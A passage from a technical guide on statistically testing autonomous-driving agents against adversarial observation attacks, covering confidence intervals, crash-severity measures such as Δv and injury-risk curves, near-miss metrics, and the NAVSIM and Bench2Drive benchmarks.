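The curve of crash rate against attack budget starts at the crash rate without an attack. The budget where it begins to climb is roughly the largest error the agent tolerates, and a steep climb is a reason to test more budgets in that region. For example, the left-turn SAC agent crashed in 0.6% of episodes at ε = 0.01 and 64.6% at ε = 0.03, so it should also be tested at 0.015, 0.02 and 0.025. The curve must flatten near 100%, and budgets in that range no longer distinguish between agents. If two agents' curves cross, the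 better choice depends on how large the errors will be in use.

The measured damage may also dip as ε grows. On the HalfCheetah task, Zhu and colleagues found that reward and safety cost mostly fluctuated once ε passed 0.04. A dip usually means that the search failed, so the attack line should show the highest collision rate found at any budget up to that point. The tester should also run every attack at every budget. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the new attack's lead over two others was clearest at large budgets, so a comparison at a small budget would have understated it.

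### How precise is a measured rate?

With 25 collisions in 200 episodes, the measured rate is 12.5%, but another 200 episodes would probably give a different number. The Wilson interval expresses this uncertainty. For a measured rate p̂ in n episodes, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96\ \text{for 95\% confidence}.$$

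Here the interval runs from 8.6% to 17.8%. If many testers repeated the whole experiment, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The next table shows how the interval narrows when the measured rate is 10%.

| Collisions / episodes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 5 / 50 | 4.3% to 21.4% |
| 10 / 100 | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 50 / 500 | 7.7% to 12.9% |
| 1,000 / 10,000 | 9.4% to 10.6% |

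Halving the width of a confidence interval takes about four times as many episodes. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, runs ten episodes per task and warns that this leaves an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way near a success rate of 50%. It recommends at least 100 episodes per task for comparing policies on single tasks.

The simpler textbook interval, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1−p̂)/n), fails when there are no collisions, because its width is then zero. If an agent's true collision rate is p, its chance of completing 500 episodes without a collision is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% at p = 0.6%. The upper limit after such a result is therefore about 0.6%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of episodes. The two-sided Wilson interval has a slightly higher upper limit of 0.76%. After ten episodes without a collision, that limit would be 28%, as a table in *LLMs as MDP Designers*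 (2026) shows.

All of these formulas assume independent episodes. Running 20 routes ten times each produces 200 episodes that are not independent, so they contain less information than episodes on 200 different routes. The tester can then use a bootstrap, drawing 20 routes at random with replacement and recalculating the collision rate from all their episodes. After repeating this thousands of times, the tester takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

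The formulas also assume that the tester fixed the number of episodes in advance. Checking the interval after every batch and stopping once it looks convincing produces too many false findings. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) offers a method that allows early stopping without this error. The method needed up to 70% fewer robot trials than standard fixed-size tests.

### One trained agent is one observation

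Two training runs of the same algorithm can produce agents with different weaknesses, because the network starts from random weights and the agent tries random actions. A narrow interval from 10,000 episodes describes one agent and gives almost no information about the next one the algorithm would produce. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single training seed "an anecdote". *Same Label, Different Interface* (2026) states that the statistical unit in robot learning is one independently trained policy, and that the 128 environments used to evaluate it "are not training replicates".

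Suppose a tester trains five agents with different seeds and runs each for 500 episodes. Their collision rates are 4%, 5%, 6%, 9% and 21%, with a mean of 9%. Pooling all 2,500 episodes gives a Wilson interval of 7.9% to 10.2%, which excludes four of the five agents. Treating each agent as one observation gives

$$\bar X\pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}=9\%\pm2.776\times\frac{6.96\%}{\sqrt5},$$

or 0.4% to 17.6%, where s is the standard deviation between agents and t comes from a standard table for five observations. Even this interval describes only the mean. As *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, someone who cares about each agent's behaviour needs a measure of the spread, such as a tolerance interval, which aims to cover a stated share of all agents. With five agents, the plainest solution is to print all five rates.

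The recommended number of training runs varies widely. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, found that intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and chose ten. *Position* (2024) measured how often bootstrap intervals contained the true value and concluded that trustworthy intervals need at least 100 seeds per algorithm and task. The second finding matters more, because a narrow interval is no use if it often misses the true value, but few driving studies could run that many seeds.

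For comparing two training methods, a standard formula gives the number of runs needed for each. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ, the tester needs about

$$n\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where σ is the standard deviation between training runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates 16 runs for a difference of 5 percentage points and about 100 for 2 points, which fits a σ of roughly 5 points. Its σ comes from post-training, a late stage in building AI models, so a driving test has to measure its own. In the five-agent example, σ is 7 points, and detecting a 5-point difference would take about 31 runs per method.

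*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a popular way to handle erratic results, the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of runs before averaging. It suits comparisons of typical reward, but in a safety test it could remove the agent with the 21% collision rate, the agent that most needs attention.

If the attack uses trained adversaries, each agent's attacked collision rate is its collision rate against the strongest adversary, measured on fresh episodes. The tester can then calculate the spread between agents as before.

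The Wilson interval also works for claims about how reliably training produces an acceptable agent, with training runs counted in place of episodes. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses it this way. If all 50 runs succeed, the interval for the chance that a new run will succeed is 92.9% to 100%.

### Comparing two agents on the same starting conditions

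Some starting conditions are harder than others. If agents A and B each drive 500 episodes with the same starting conditions, for example, the tester can compare them episode by episode, which removes much of the variation in difficulty.

| | B collides | B does not collide |
|---|---|---|
| **A collides** | 28 | 27 |
| **A does not collide** | 12 | 433 |

Agent A collides in 55 episodes (11%) and B in 40 (8%). Only the 39 episodes with different outcomes show which agent is better. With b = 27 and c = 12, the difference and its 95% interval are

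$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=3.0\pm2.4\ \text{percentage points}.$$

The interval runs from 0.6 to 5.4 points. If the two agents had driven separate sets of 500 episodes with the same totals, it would run from −0.6 to 6.6 and include zero. McNemar's test provides a check. If the agents were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that crashed in any of the 39 episodes, and a split at least as uneven as 27 to 12 would occur about 2.4% of the time.

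The same table works for one agent with and without an attack, and it needs no rule about fault. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) makes a similar comparison for drones whose control a supervisor briefly takes over, counting the pairs in which the interrupted drone later collides and the uninterrupted one does not. Counting only these pairs can mislead, because chance also produces pairs with the opposite result. When Li and colleagues reran their test unchanged, the collision outcome flipped in 5% to 6% of episodes, depending on the driving system. If the simulator's results vary like this, the tester should run the clean condition twice to see how many flips occur without an attack.

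With many agents, tasks and attacks, some differences will look convincing by chance. Among 20 comparisons of equally good agents, one on average will fall outside its 95% limits. The tester can name the main comparison in advance or use a stricter significance threshold, such as 5% divided by the number of comparisons.

### Rare crashes

The precision of an estimate of a low collision rate depends mainly on the number of crashes observed. Estimating the rate to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 crashes, or 960,000 episodes at one crash per 10,000. Even showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without a crash.

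Importance sampling reduces the work by making dangerous conditions more common in the test and correcting for it afterwards. If condition x has probability f(x) in ordinary traffic and g(x) in the test, each episode receives the weight f(x)/g(x), and the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}.$$

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one of every 1,000 ordinary episodes, and the tester raises this to one in two. A hard-braking episode then has weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and every other episode has weight 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. In 1,000 test episodes, the agent crashes in 100 of the 500 with hard braking and in none of the others. The raw collision rate is 10%, but the estimate for ordinary traffic is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.02%, or one crash in 5,000 episodes.

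That estimate is more uncertain than it looks, because a single crash in an episode without hard braking would have added 0.2 percentage points and made it eleven times as high. The test measured the danger from hard braking well, but the absence of crashes in the 500 episodes without it does not show that such episodes are safe, since their true crash rate could still be 0.6%.

The method requires known probabilities. A generator that searches for crashes has no usable g(x), so weighting cannot convert its crash rate into one for ordinary traffic. The test must also include every condition in which the agent could crash. If a hostile driver's behaviour changes at every step, the weights for the steps multiply, and a few episodes can dominate the result. Weighting adjusts for the traffic but not for how often attacks happen, so the result is the collision rate in ordinary traffic when someone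 is always attacking. A real-world rate would also require the probability of an attack, which is rarely known.

### Time to first crash and the worst episodes

Two agents can have the same collision rate even though one crashes after ten seconds and the other after a minute. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore also reports how many steps an agent lasts among hostile highway traffic, averaged over 100 runs.

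The average time to a crash can mislead because most episodes end for other reasons. Suppose that 20 of 100 episodes crash after an average of 15 seconds and the other 80 run to the one-minute limit. The average crash-free time over all 100 episodes is then 51 seconds. An agent that reaches its goal quickly also has short episodes, and these must not count as early crashes. A survival curve handles both cases by estimating the share of episodes still free of a crash at each moment. An episode that ends safely is included in the calculation only until it ends.

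The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome in the worst share of episodes, such as the worst 5%. It adds nothing to the collision rate if the outcome is only "crash" or "no crash". At a collision rate of 2%, the worst 5% of episodes contain all the crashes, so the CVaR is 2% divided by 5%, or 40%. CVaR is useful for graded outcomes, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle or, for severity, Δv. If the five closest approaches in 100 episodes are 0, 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 metres, the CVaR at 5% is 0.4 metres. An agent with the same two collisions but three near misses at 3 metres would have a CVaR of 1.8 metres, which suggests that it usually keeps a larger margin.

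The 5% cut-off is a choice, and with 100 episodes the result depends on only five of them. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) avoids a cut-off by using an exponential utility, which gives worse episodes more weight. The aim is a guaranteed lower bound on this risk-adjusted reward under attack. The paper's budget ε applies to all perturbations in an episode combined, so its results are not comparable with those from a per-step limit.

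## Measuring how severe the crashes are

A collision rate counts a scrape at walking pace the same as a head-on crash at full speed. Most real crashes of automated vehicles are minor. In *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025), 75.5% of the crashes caused slight damage, 14% moderate damage and 2.8% severe damage.

Studies that attack a driving agent's observations mostly report whether a collision happened, not how severe it was. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* reports success rate, collision rate and average speed, with their variation between training runs. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same three measures. *Off the Rails* (2026), which attacks planners that turn sensor data directly into a path, adds a measure of near misses. *D4+* (2025) does measure severity, but it comes from a related field in which the attacker drives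 a hostile car instead of falsifying observations. It reports the difference in speed between the colliding vehicles, which was 25 km/h in the worst crash.

Agents with similar collision rates can have crashes of very different severity. At ε = 0.03 in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, the FNI agent crashed in 49.75% of episodes and the TD3 agent in 45.25%, but their average speeds were 13.45 and 8.20 m/s. If each hit a stationary car at its average speed, the FNI agent's crashes would involve 2.7 times as much energy. The real ratio is unknown, because average speed can differ greatly from speed at impact. About half of the TD3 agent's episodes ended with neither a success nor a collision, and any slow driving in those episodes would have lowered its average.

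### From impact speed to Δv

The simplest measure of severity is the relative speed at impact, which is the size of the difference between the two vehicles' velocities. Because velocity includes direction, two cars that each travel at 15 m/s have a relative speed of 30 m/s if they meet head-on and about 21 m/s if they meet at a right angle. The ego vehicle's own speed is not a substitute, since a car standing still in a junction can be hit at 15 m/s.

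Kinetic energy brings in mass. If two vehicles of masses m₁ and m₂ stay together after the impact, the energy that goes into crushing them is

$$E=\frac12\,\frac{m_1m_2}{m_1+m_2}\,v_{\text{rel}}^2.$$

For two 1,500-kilogram cars, this energy is 24 kilojoules at a relative speed of 8 m/s and 150 kilojoules at 20 m/s. It describes the crash as a whole, but the people in the lighter vehicle are usually injured more severely.

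Δv captures this difference. It is the change in one vehicle's velocity caused by the collision, and Wieberneit, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks*, derive it from the conservation of momentum. Suppose both vehicles move along the same line at v₁ and v₂ and stay together afterwards. Their total momentum is the same before and after, so their shared final velocity is

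$$v'=\frac{m_1v_1+m_2v_2}{m_1+m_2}.$$

Subtracting this from each vehicle's original velocity gives

$$\Delta v_1=\frac{m_2}{m_1+m_2}\,|v_1-v_2|,\qquad \Delta v_2=\frac{m_1}{m_1+m_2}\,|v_1-v_2|.$$

When two vehicles of equal mass collide, each vehicle's Δv is half the closing speed. If a 1,500-kilogram car and a 2,500-kilogram car collide at a closing speed of 16 m/s, the lighter car's Δv is 10 m/s and the heavier car's is 6 m/s. Wieberneit and colleagues give the extreme case of a 200-kilogram motorcycle and a 20-tonne lorry closing at 10 m/s. The motorcycle's Δv is 9.9 m/s and the lorry's is 0.1 m/s, whichever runs into the other.

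Real vehicles rebound a little. If they separate at 20% of the closing speed, both values of Δv are 20% higher. The same formula works for collisions at an angle if the velocities are treated as vectors. However, an off-centre hit also makes the vehicles spin, and the formula then tends to overstate Δv.

### From Δv to injury and death

Doctors grade each injury on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable). A person's maximum score, or MAIS, is the highest grade among their injuries, so "MAIS 3+" means they have at least one injury graded 3 (serious) or higher.

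Wieberneit and colleagues use curves that the US agency NHTSA published in 2022, which convert Δv into the probability of an injury of each grade or worse. Frontal and rear-end collisions have separate curves because the direction of impact matters. The chance of a MAIS 3+ injury reaches 1% at a Δv of 23.19 km/h (6.4 m/s) in a frontal collision and at 30.86 km/h (8.6 m/s) for people whose vehicle is hit from behind. *D4+* describes its worst crash, with a speed difference of 25 km/h, as severe. Between cars of equal mass, that difference gives a Δv of only 12.5 km/h, so by this standard the crash was milder than its speed difference suggests.

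Above 85 km/h, the rear-end curve for any injury at all is inconsistent with the curves for more serious injuries, so Wieberneit and colleagues do not use it at those speeds.

A much simpler formula is Joksch's rule, which estimates a car occupant's risk of death as

$$P(\text{death})\approx\left(\frac{\Delta v}{31.74\ \text{m/s}}\right)^4,$$

with a maximum of 1. The constant is 71 miles per hour, as Porav and Newman (2019), in *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision*, state it. The risk is 0.06% at a Δv of 5 m/s, 1% at 10 m/s, 5% at 15 m/s and 16% at 20 m/s.

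The rule dates from 1993, when most cars on the road had no airbags, so it probably overstates the risk in a modern car. Because it raises Δv to the fourth power, a Δv that is 10% too high makes the estimated risk 46% too high, and the 20% increase in Δv from rebound roughly doubles the estimate.

Joksch's rule ignores the direction of impact, unlike NHTSA's newer curves. Those curves give a 1% chance of serious injury at one Δv for frontal collisions and at another for rear-end collisions. Joksch's rule gives a 0.17% risk of death at the frontal value and 0.53% at the rear-end value. The rule is good enough to compare agents whose crashes are of similar types, but estimating how many people would be hurt requires curves for each direction.

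Some metrics convert injury risk into a score, which can distort comparisons. *EPSM* (2025), a safety metric for perception systems, estimates the probability of injury from relative velocity and impact direction, then maps it to a severity between 0 and 1. Only crashes with at least a 50% chance of death score 0.8 or more. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses four levels, from 0.9 for little or no effect to 0 for a high probability of death. If a tester averaged these scores over test runs, with 1 for a run without a crash, one crash with a high probability of death would lower the average as much as ten crashes with little or no effect.

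### Pedestrians

Injury risk curves for car occupants do not apply to pedestrians, who have no crumple zone, seat belt or airbag. Differences in mass also matter little, because the car is so much heavier than the person. When a 1,500-kilogram car hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian, the pedestrian's change in velocity (Δv) is about 95% of the closing speed. Pedestrian curves therefore use the car's speed at impact.

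Porav and Newman use a curve based on 2,127 pedestrians in German accidents between 1999 and 2007:

$$P(\text{death})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,6.9-0.09v}},$$

where v is the impact speed in km/h. It gives 1.5% at 30 km/h, 8% at 50 km/h and 35% at 70 km/h. At 54 km/h, or 15 m/s, the pedestrian's risk is 11.5%. If the car hit a stationary car of equal mass at that speed, Joksch's rule would give each occupant a risk of 0.3%. The curve fails at very low speeds, since it gives a 0.1% risk of death even at zero.

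Porav and Newman used both formulas to train agents that brake and steer when a collision is at most 1.5 seconds away. One agent lost a point for every person involved in a collision, and the other lost points in proportion to each person's risk of death. Both agents did better than braking in a straight line, and the one trained on the risk of death did best.

An adversary could use the same formulas to maximize estimated harm. Fan and colleagues' adversary earns 1 point for any collision, so its reward doesn't favor severe ones. Rewarding estimated harm instead would direct the search toward the most harmful crashes, though the adversary might find fewer crashes overall.

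### Expected harm per episode

Suppose agent A crashes in 10% of episodes at a closing speed of 20 m/s, and agent B crashes in 20% at 8 m/s. Every car weighs 1,500 kg and the cars do not rebound, so Δv is 10 m/s in A's crashes and 4 m/s in B's. The next table shows the average of each measure over all episodes, counting an episode without a crash as zero.

| Average per episode | Agent A | Agent B | A divided by B |
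|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Closing speed at impact | 2.0 m/s | 1.6 m/s | 1.25 |
| Crash energy | 15 kJ | 4.8 kJ | 3.1 |
| Risk of death for one occupant (Joksch) | 0.099% | 0.005% | 19.5 |

Agent B collides twice as often as agent A, but A's expected risk of death is about twenty times B's, at roughly one death per 1,000 episodes compared with one per 20,000. The size of that gap depends on the fourth power in Joksch's rule, but A is worse under any severity measure that rises at least in proportion to speed.

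In general, expected harm per episode is

$$H=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\,h(\Delta v_i),$$

where $c_i$ marks episodes with a collision, as in the collision rate, and h converts Δv into harm, such as the risk of death. *Will it stop?* (2026), a study of automatic emergency braking, uses the same idea. It multiplies the probability that the system fails at a given speed by the probability of injury in a collision at that speed. It assumes that the car does not slow down at all before impact, which makes the estimate cautious.

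The average severity of crashes can fall even when an attack makes an agent less safe. Suppose an agent has 20 crashes in 1,000 episodes without an attack, each with a Δv of 10 m/s. An attack leaves those crashes unchanged and adds 180 more at 2 m/s. The average Δv per crash falls from 10 to 2.8 m/s. Expected harm per episode rises by 1.4%, which correctly reflects the small risk of death from the added crashes. The tester should still report the collision rate, since 180 additional minor crashes would matter to passengers and insurers.

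The tester has to estimate the harm from each crash before averaging. Two crashes with Δv of 2 and 18 m/s have an average Δv of 10 m/s, for which Joksch's rule gives a risk of 1%. Applying the rule to each crash first gives an average risk of 5.2%, almost all of it from the faster crash.

For the same reason, a few severe crashes can dominate the total. One crash at 15 m/s contributes about ten times as much risk as 20 crashes at 4 m/s combined. An uncertainty interval should come from resampling whole episodes, and it will often be wide.

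The sum should also include people outside the ego vehicle. In the 16 m/s collision between cars of 1,500 and 2,500 kilograms, the risk of death is nearly eight times as high in the lighter car. If the ego vehicle is the heavier one, counting only its occupants leaves out most of the harm.

Expected harm can also be used to estimate what a larger perturbation budget could do. In the earlier braking example, the square of the impact speed is proportional to the error in distance, so under Joksch's rule, doubling the error quadruples the risk of death. This holds until the error is large enough that the car hits the obstacle at its original speed.

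### Three recent uses of severity

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CCFM*, generate traffic in which another car hits the ego vehicle in a chosen way, such as from the side or head-on. They measure severity as the average relative speed at impact, counting only episodes with a collision. Their Criticality Score combines this with the collision rate:

$$\mathrm{CS}=\frac12\left(\frac{\mathrm{CR}}{\max\mathrm{CR}}+\frac{\mathrm{MS}}{\max\mathrm{MS}}\right),$$

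where MS is the average relative speed and each maximum is the highest value among the methods in the comparison. The paper's definition also multiplies CR by the share of collisions that were of the requested type, but the scores below match the formula without that factor. The last column, which is not in the paper, multiplies the two measures.

| Generator | Collision rate | Average relative speed | Criticality Score | Rate × speed |
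|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDiff | 4.0% | 0.3 m/s | 0.10 | 0.01 m/s |
| SAFE-SIM | 25.8% | 0.8 m/s | 0.42 | 0.21 m/s |
| STRIVE | 20.8% | 1.9 m/s | 0.56 | 0.40 m/s |
| CCFM | 46.4% | 2.8 m/s | 1.00 | 1.30 m/s |

The score depends on which methods are in the table. Removing CCFM would raise STRIVE's score from 0.56 to 0.90, even though its crashes would be the same. Averaging the two measures also hides large differences in harm, since agents A and B from the example above would score 0.75 and 0.70.

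Most of CCFM's collisions are light, but the standard deviation of their relative speed, 4.9 m/s, is larger than the average, so some happen at much higher speeds. A distribution of speeds would be more informative than the average. The paper does not separate avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones, so a high score may partly reflect crashes that no agent could have prevented.

Cornelisse and colleagues report such a distribution for Δv in their self-play study. It covers only at-fault collisions.

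| | Without human data | With human data |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions in 10,000 scenes | 213 | 62 |
| Average Δv | 2.10 m/s | 1.78 m/s |
| Highest Δv | 14.80 m/s | 7.36 m/s |
| Share above 5 mph (2.2 m/s) | 61.6% | 56.9% |
| Share above 15 mph (6.7 m/s) | 23.3% | 2.0% |

The two agents' crashes are about equally severe on average, but the agent without human data had more of the fastest ones. If the shares apply to all the collisions listed, it had about 50 crashes above 15 mph and the other agent had about one. In NHTSA's curve for frontal crashes, the chance of serious injury reaches 1% at a Δv close to 15 mph.

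The average of 2.10 m/s cannot be right for the same set of crashes, because the published shares alone imply an average of at least 2.5 m/s. The study's main text also uses "impact velocity" for what its table calls Δv. When two cars of equal mass collide, their relative speed is twice Δv, so confusing the two changes the result of Joksch's rule by a factor of 16. Any report of Δv should state the formula and the masses used to calculate it.

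*Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) makes severity depend on the point of impact. Its model covers each vehicle with three overlapping circles, for the front, middle and rear, and gives each pair of circles a weight. The weight is 20 when a front hits a middle section, 5 for front against front, and 1 for every other pair. Severity is this weight multiplied by an energy term. Risk is the expected severity over all the positions, headings and speeds the other vehicle might have.

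In one set of examples, a vehicle travelling at 13.89 m/s hits a stationary car from the side. The risk peaks at 107,000 units for a hit near the front, 121,000 at the driver's door and 69,000 near the rear. The peak for the rear hit is 36% lower than for the front hit; the paper's "64%" is the share that remains. These differences come from weights chosen for illustration, not from injury data.

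The energy term is also questionable. For a head-on collision it uses the sum of the squared speeds, but the energy that crushes the vehicles depends on the square of the summed speeds. At the speeds in the paper's examples, 15 and 5 m/s, the model's energy term before weighting is 1.25 times as large for a head-on collision as for a rear-end one, when it should be 4 times as large. A tester could keep the separate impact zones and replace the energy term and weights with injury curves for each direction. A simulated test does not need the calculation over uncertain positions, because the simulator records exactly where the vehicles touched.

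### Near misses

Near misses provide evidence when crashes are rare. The most common measure of a near miss is time-to-collision (TTC), the time until two road users would touch if both kept the same speed and direction. For a car closing on the one ahead, TTC is the gap divided by the closing speed, so a 20-metre gap at a closing speed of 8 m/s gives 2.5 seconds.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) measured TTC in a closed-loop attack on cars that share sensor data. False data made a stopped vehicle appear outside the lane it was partly blocking. In 4 of 10 cases the victim braked later, and the TTC fell from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5. In the worst case it was 0.1 seconds at 22 km/h, a gap of about 60 centimetres. In *Off the Rails*, raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 raised the collision rate from 30.38% to 50.63% and a TTC measure from 45.57% to 72.15%. The TTC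 measure is probably the share of runs in which TTC fell below a limit.

Reports of time to collision (TTC) should include the closing speed, because TTC doesn't measure severity. At a TTC of 1 second, a car closing at 2 m/s can avoid a collision by braking at 1 m/s², but one closing at 20 m/s needs 10 m/s², which is more than the left-turn agent's maximum of 7.6 m/s².

Time-to-collision (TTC) is also a poor measure for left turns. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr et al., 2022) explains that TTC suits car-following but is often infinite at intersections, where the predicted paths cross but the vehicles rarely reach the same point at exactly the same time. If the ego vehicle will clear the oncoming lane in 2.0 seconds and the other car will arrive in 2.3, no collision is predicted and the TTC is infinite, although the margin is only 0.3 seconds. That margin,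 called the post-encroachment time once both vehicles have passed, is the better measure here. The paper recommends combining several metrics at urban intersections.

TTC to the car ahead also does not measure the danger of being hit from behind. In another attack in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, false data made the victim brake on 9 of 12 clear roads, cutting its speed by an average of 52% in one second. The victim's TTC would be infinite because nothing was in front of it, but a car following closely could hit it. The tester should calculate TTC for every nearby vehicle, using true positions instead of the perturbed ones the agent observes.

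### What the simulator has to get right

SUMO, highway-env, MetaDrive and CARLA do not model how a car's body crushes or how its occupants move. A tester can still calculate Δv by assigning each vehicle a mass, recording both velocities just before contact and applying the momentum formula. Wieberneit and colleagues did this for possible collisions in SUMO, using masses from 300 kilograms for a motorcycle to 20 tonnes for a lorry. Velocities recorded after contact are less reliable, because a physics engine that treats cars as rigid bodies may make them bounce unrealistically.

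The log should also include the headings, the point of contact and the type of road user. Time steps must be short because a car braking at 7.6 m/s² loses 7.6 m/s in one second, so with one-second steps the recorded impact speed could be wrong by nearly that much. With steps of 0.1 seconds, the error is at most about 0.8 m/s.

Other drivers' reactions affect severity even when they can't prevent the crash. If an oncoming driver brakes at 7.6 m/s² for the last half-second before impact, the car slows from 15 to 11.2 m/s. Against a stationary ego vehicle, this cuts the risk of death under Joksch's rule by 69%. Replayed traffic never brakes in response, so testing with it overstates the harm in such crashes.

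Errors that affect every agent equally matter less when comparing agents. If every closing speed is 20% too high, Joksch's rule roughly doubles the estimated risk for all agents, but the ratios between them stay the same as long as no estimate reaches the maximum of 1. But if one agent tends to stop in the junction and another to drive into other cars, replayed traffic will overstate the first agent's harm more than the second's.

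## Testing driving systems that work from camera images

The left-turn agent receives 26 numbers and returns an acceleration. In an end-to-end driving system, one neural network turns images from several cameras, sometimes with laser scans, into a planned path for the next few seconds. A separate controller steers and brakes to follow that path. Most of these systems learn by imitating recorded driving, as *DriveE2E* notes, rather than by reinforcement learning. An adversary can attack them in the same way as the left-turn agent, by calculating how each pixel affects the path.

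The perturbation budget is harder to interpret for camera images than for positions measured in metres. A colour image of 1,600 by 900 pixels contains 4.32 million values on a scale from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8, which a person would hardly notice. No formula converts this budget into metres, because the effect of a pixel change on the perceived position of a car depends on the network, so testers have to measure the effect on the planned path.

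Many recent planners report results on two benchmarks, which differ in almost everything that matters for an attack test.

| | NAVSIM | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Real recordings | Rendered by CARLA |
| Length of one test | 4 seconds | A route of about 150 metres |
| When the planner receives images | Once, at the start | Throughout the route |
| Other traffic | Repeats its recorded movements | Reacts to the ego vehicle |
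| Main score | PDM score, 0 to 1 | Driving score, 0 to 100 |

### NAVSIM

NAVSIM draws on about 120 hours of city driving. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), it keeps moments when the car's next movements do not simply continue its previous ones. *BLUE* (2026) reports that the test set has about 12,000 of these moments.

In each test, the planner receives the sensor data and returns a path for the next four seconds. A controller then drives a simple model of the car along this path, while all other road users follow their recorded tracks. The planner receives no new images during the drive. *FlowR2A* calls this a closed-loop simulation because a controller corrects the car's course. For the planner, however, the test is open-loop because its choices never change what it observes.

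The PDM score takes its name from the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner:

$$\mathrm{PDMS}=\mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}.$$

NC is 1 if the car causes no collision and normally 0 if it does. DAC is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise. EP is the car's progress as a fraction of the estimated maximum it could safely make, TTC is a check on time-to-collision, and C is comfort. A safe, comfortable path that makes 80% of the estimated maximum progress scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12 = 0.92, but the same path scores 0 if a collision sets NC to 0.

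The formula applies to single scenes, and *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying it to averages. Suppose a planner is tested on two scenes. It collides in one and leaves the road in the other, with everything else perfect. Both scenes score 0, so the average score is 0. But NC and DAC each average 0.5, and putting those averages into the formula gives 0.25.

NAVSIM v2 adds checks on driving direction, traffic lights, lane keeping and another aspect of comfort. It does not penalize violations that the human driver also committed. It also offers a second stage, in which the planner plans again from synthetic images of positions near the end of its first path, and the positions nearest that end count most (*Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster*, 2026). This tests whether the planner can recover from a deviation, though the images are generated before the test begins and the traffic still does not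 react.

### Bench2Drive and the driving score

Bench2Drive has 220 short routes in CARLA, five for each of 44 types of scenario, so the success rate for any one type is very imprecise. Three successes out of five give a Wilson interval of 23% to 88%. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) finds that most planners have trouble with accident and construction sites, junctions without traffic lights, leaving a parking space and giving way to emergency vehicles.

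Each route contains one dangerous situation, and planners have usually trained in the towns where they are tested, as *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) points out. For these reasons, *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) argues that a good result is weak evidence of how a planner will perform on long drives or in unfamiliar places.

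The driving score comes from CARLA's own leaderboard. For one route it is

$$\mathrm{DS}=\mathrm{RC}\times\prod_j p_j,$$

where RC is the percentage of the route completed and each infraction j multiplies the score by a penalty factor p.

| Infraction | Penalty factor |
|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 |
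| Running a stop sign | 0.80 |

A car that completes 80% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6.

The score doesn't show how many crashes happened or how bad they were. A car that hits another vehicle and finishes the route scores 60, the same as one that stops safely after 60% of the route. A car that finishes the route scores 50 if it hits a pedestrian and 49 if it runs two red lights. Impact speed doesn't affect the score.

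The score also depends on which rules are used. The newer CARLA rules add a penalty factor of 0.70 for driving too slowly. Bench2Drive's own rules move slow driving into a separate efficiency measure and allow more time. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* reports that the planner Hydra-NeXt scores 65.89 under the newer CARLA rules and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's.

Bench2Drive also reports a success rate. *Bench2Drive-Plan* counts a route as a success if the car finishes it with no infraction other than slow driving, so one minus the success rate is not a collision rate.

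### DERAIL: changing pixels to change the path

*Off the Rails* introduces the DERAIL attack and uses NAVSIM to test it on four planners. DiffusionDrive starts from 20 typical paths and refines them in two steps. The other three planners are versions of GTRS, which choose from fixed collections of 4,096 paths (GTRS-DP), 8,192 (GTRS-Aug) and 16,384 (GTRS-Dense). All four planners score every candidate path and return the highest-scoring one.

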